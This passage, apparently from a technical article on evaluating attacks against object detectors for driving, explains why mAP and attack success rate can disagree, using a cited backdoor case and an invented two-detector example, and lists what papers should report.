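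*BadDet+* (2026) reports a case where mAP and ASR disagree, though on 2D detectors outside the driving datasets. It examined an earlier backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger later makes objects disappear. The attack left the FCOS detector with an mAP of 4.9%, which looks like near-total success, but the ASR at an IoU of 0.5 was only 28.7%. On the DINO detector, mAP was 0.2% and ASR was 97.9%. A low mAP alone is therefore weak evidence that an attack hides objects.

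### Two detectors, opposite rankings

In this invented example, detectors A and B face the same attack on the same 100 labelled objects. A finds 90 objects on clean data and 54 under attack, while B finds 60 and 42. Neither finds anything under attack that it missed on clean data. The attack also makes B report many false objects, so B's mAP falls faster than the number of objects it finds.

| Measure (%) | Detector A | Detector B | Looks more robust |
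|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 80 | 40 | – |
| mAP under attack | 48 | 20 | A |
| Absolute drop in mAP (points) | 32 | 20 | B |
| mAP ratio | 60 | 50 | A |
| ASR, only objects found on clean data | 40 | 30 | B |
| ASR, all labelled objects | 46 | 58 | A |

All of these figures are correct, but a paper that reported only one row could support either conclusion, depending on the row. The absolute drop favours B mainly because B started with a lower mAP. The two success rates differ because B had already missed 40 objects before the attack. mAP under attack is the most useful of these measures for choosing a detector, because it shows the detection performance the car would still have. The success rate on objects found before the attack is better for judging the attack, because it leaves out failures that the attacker did not cause.

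### What a paper has to report

Other researchers can compare a robustness figure with their own only if the paper reports:

- clean and attacked scores from the same frames, with the number of scenes, frames and labelled objects in each class
- the matching rule and its thresholds, including AP at each of the four distances for nuScenes, or the number of recall levels and the difficulty set for KITTI
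- mAP and all five error terms alongside any NDS
- what counts as an attempt and as a success, with raw counts as well as percentages
- how many candidates the screening removed, separately for each detector
- the attack's budget and number of steps, and the result of an unoptimised change of the same size in the same place
- an uncertainty interval that treats the scene, not the frame or the object, as the unit

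Researchers could meet several of these requirements by publishing the detector's boxes and confidence scores for the clean and attacked inputs. Anyone could then rescore them under either dataset's scoring rule and with any definition of attack success.
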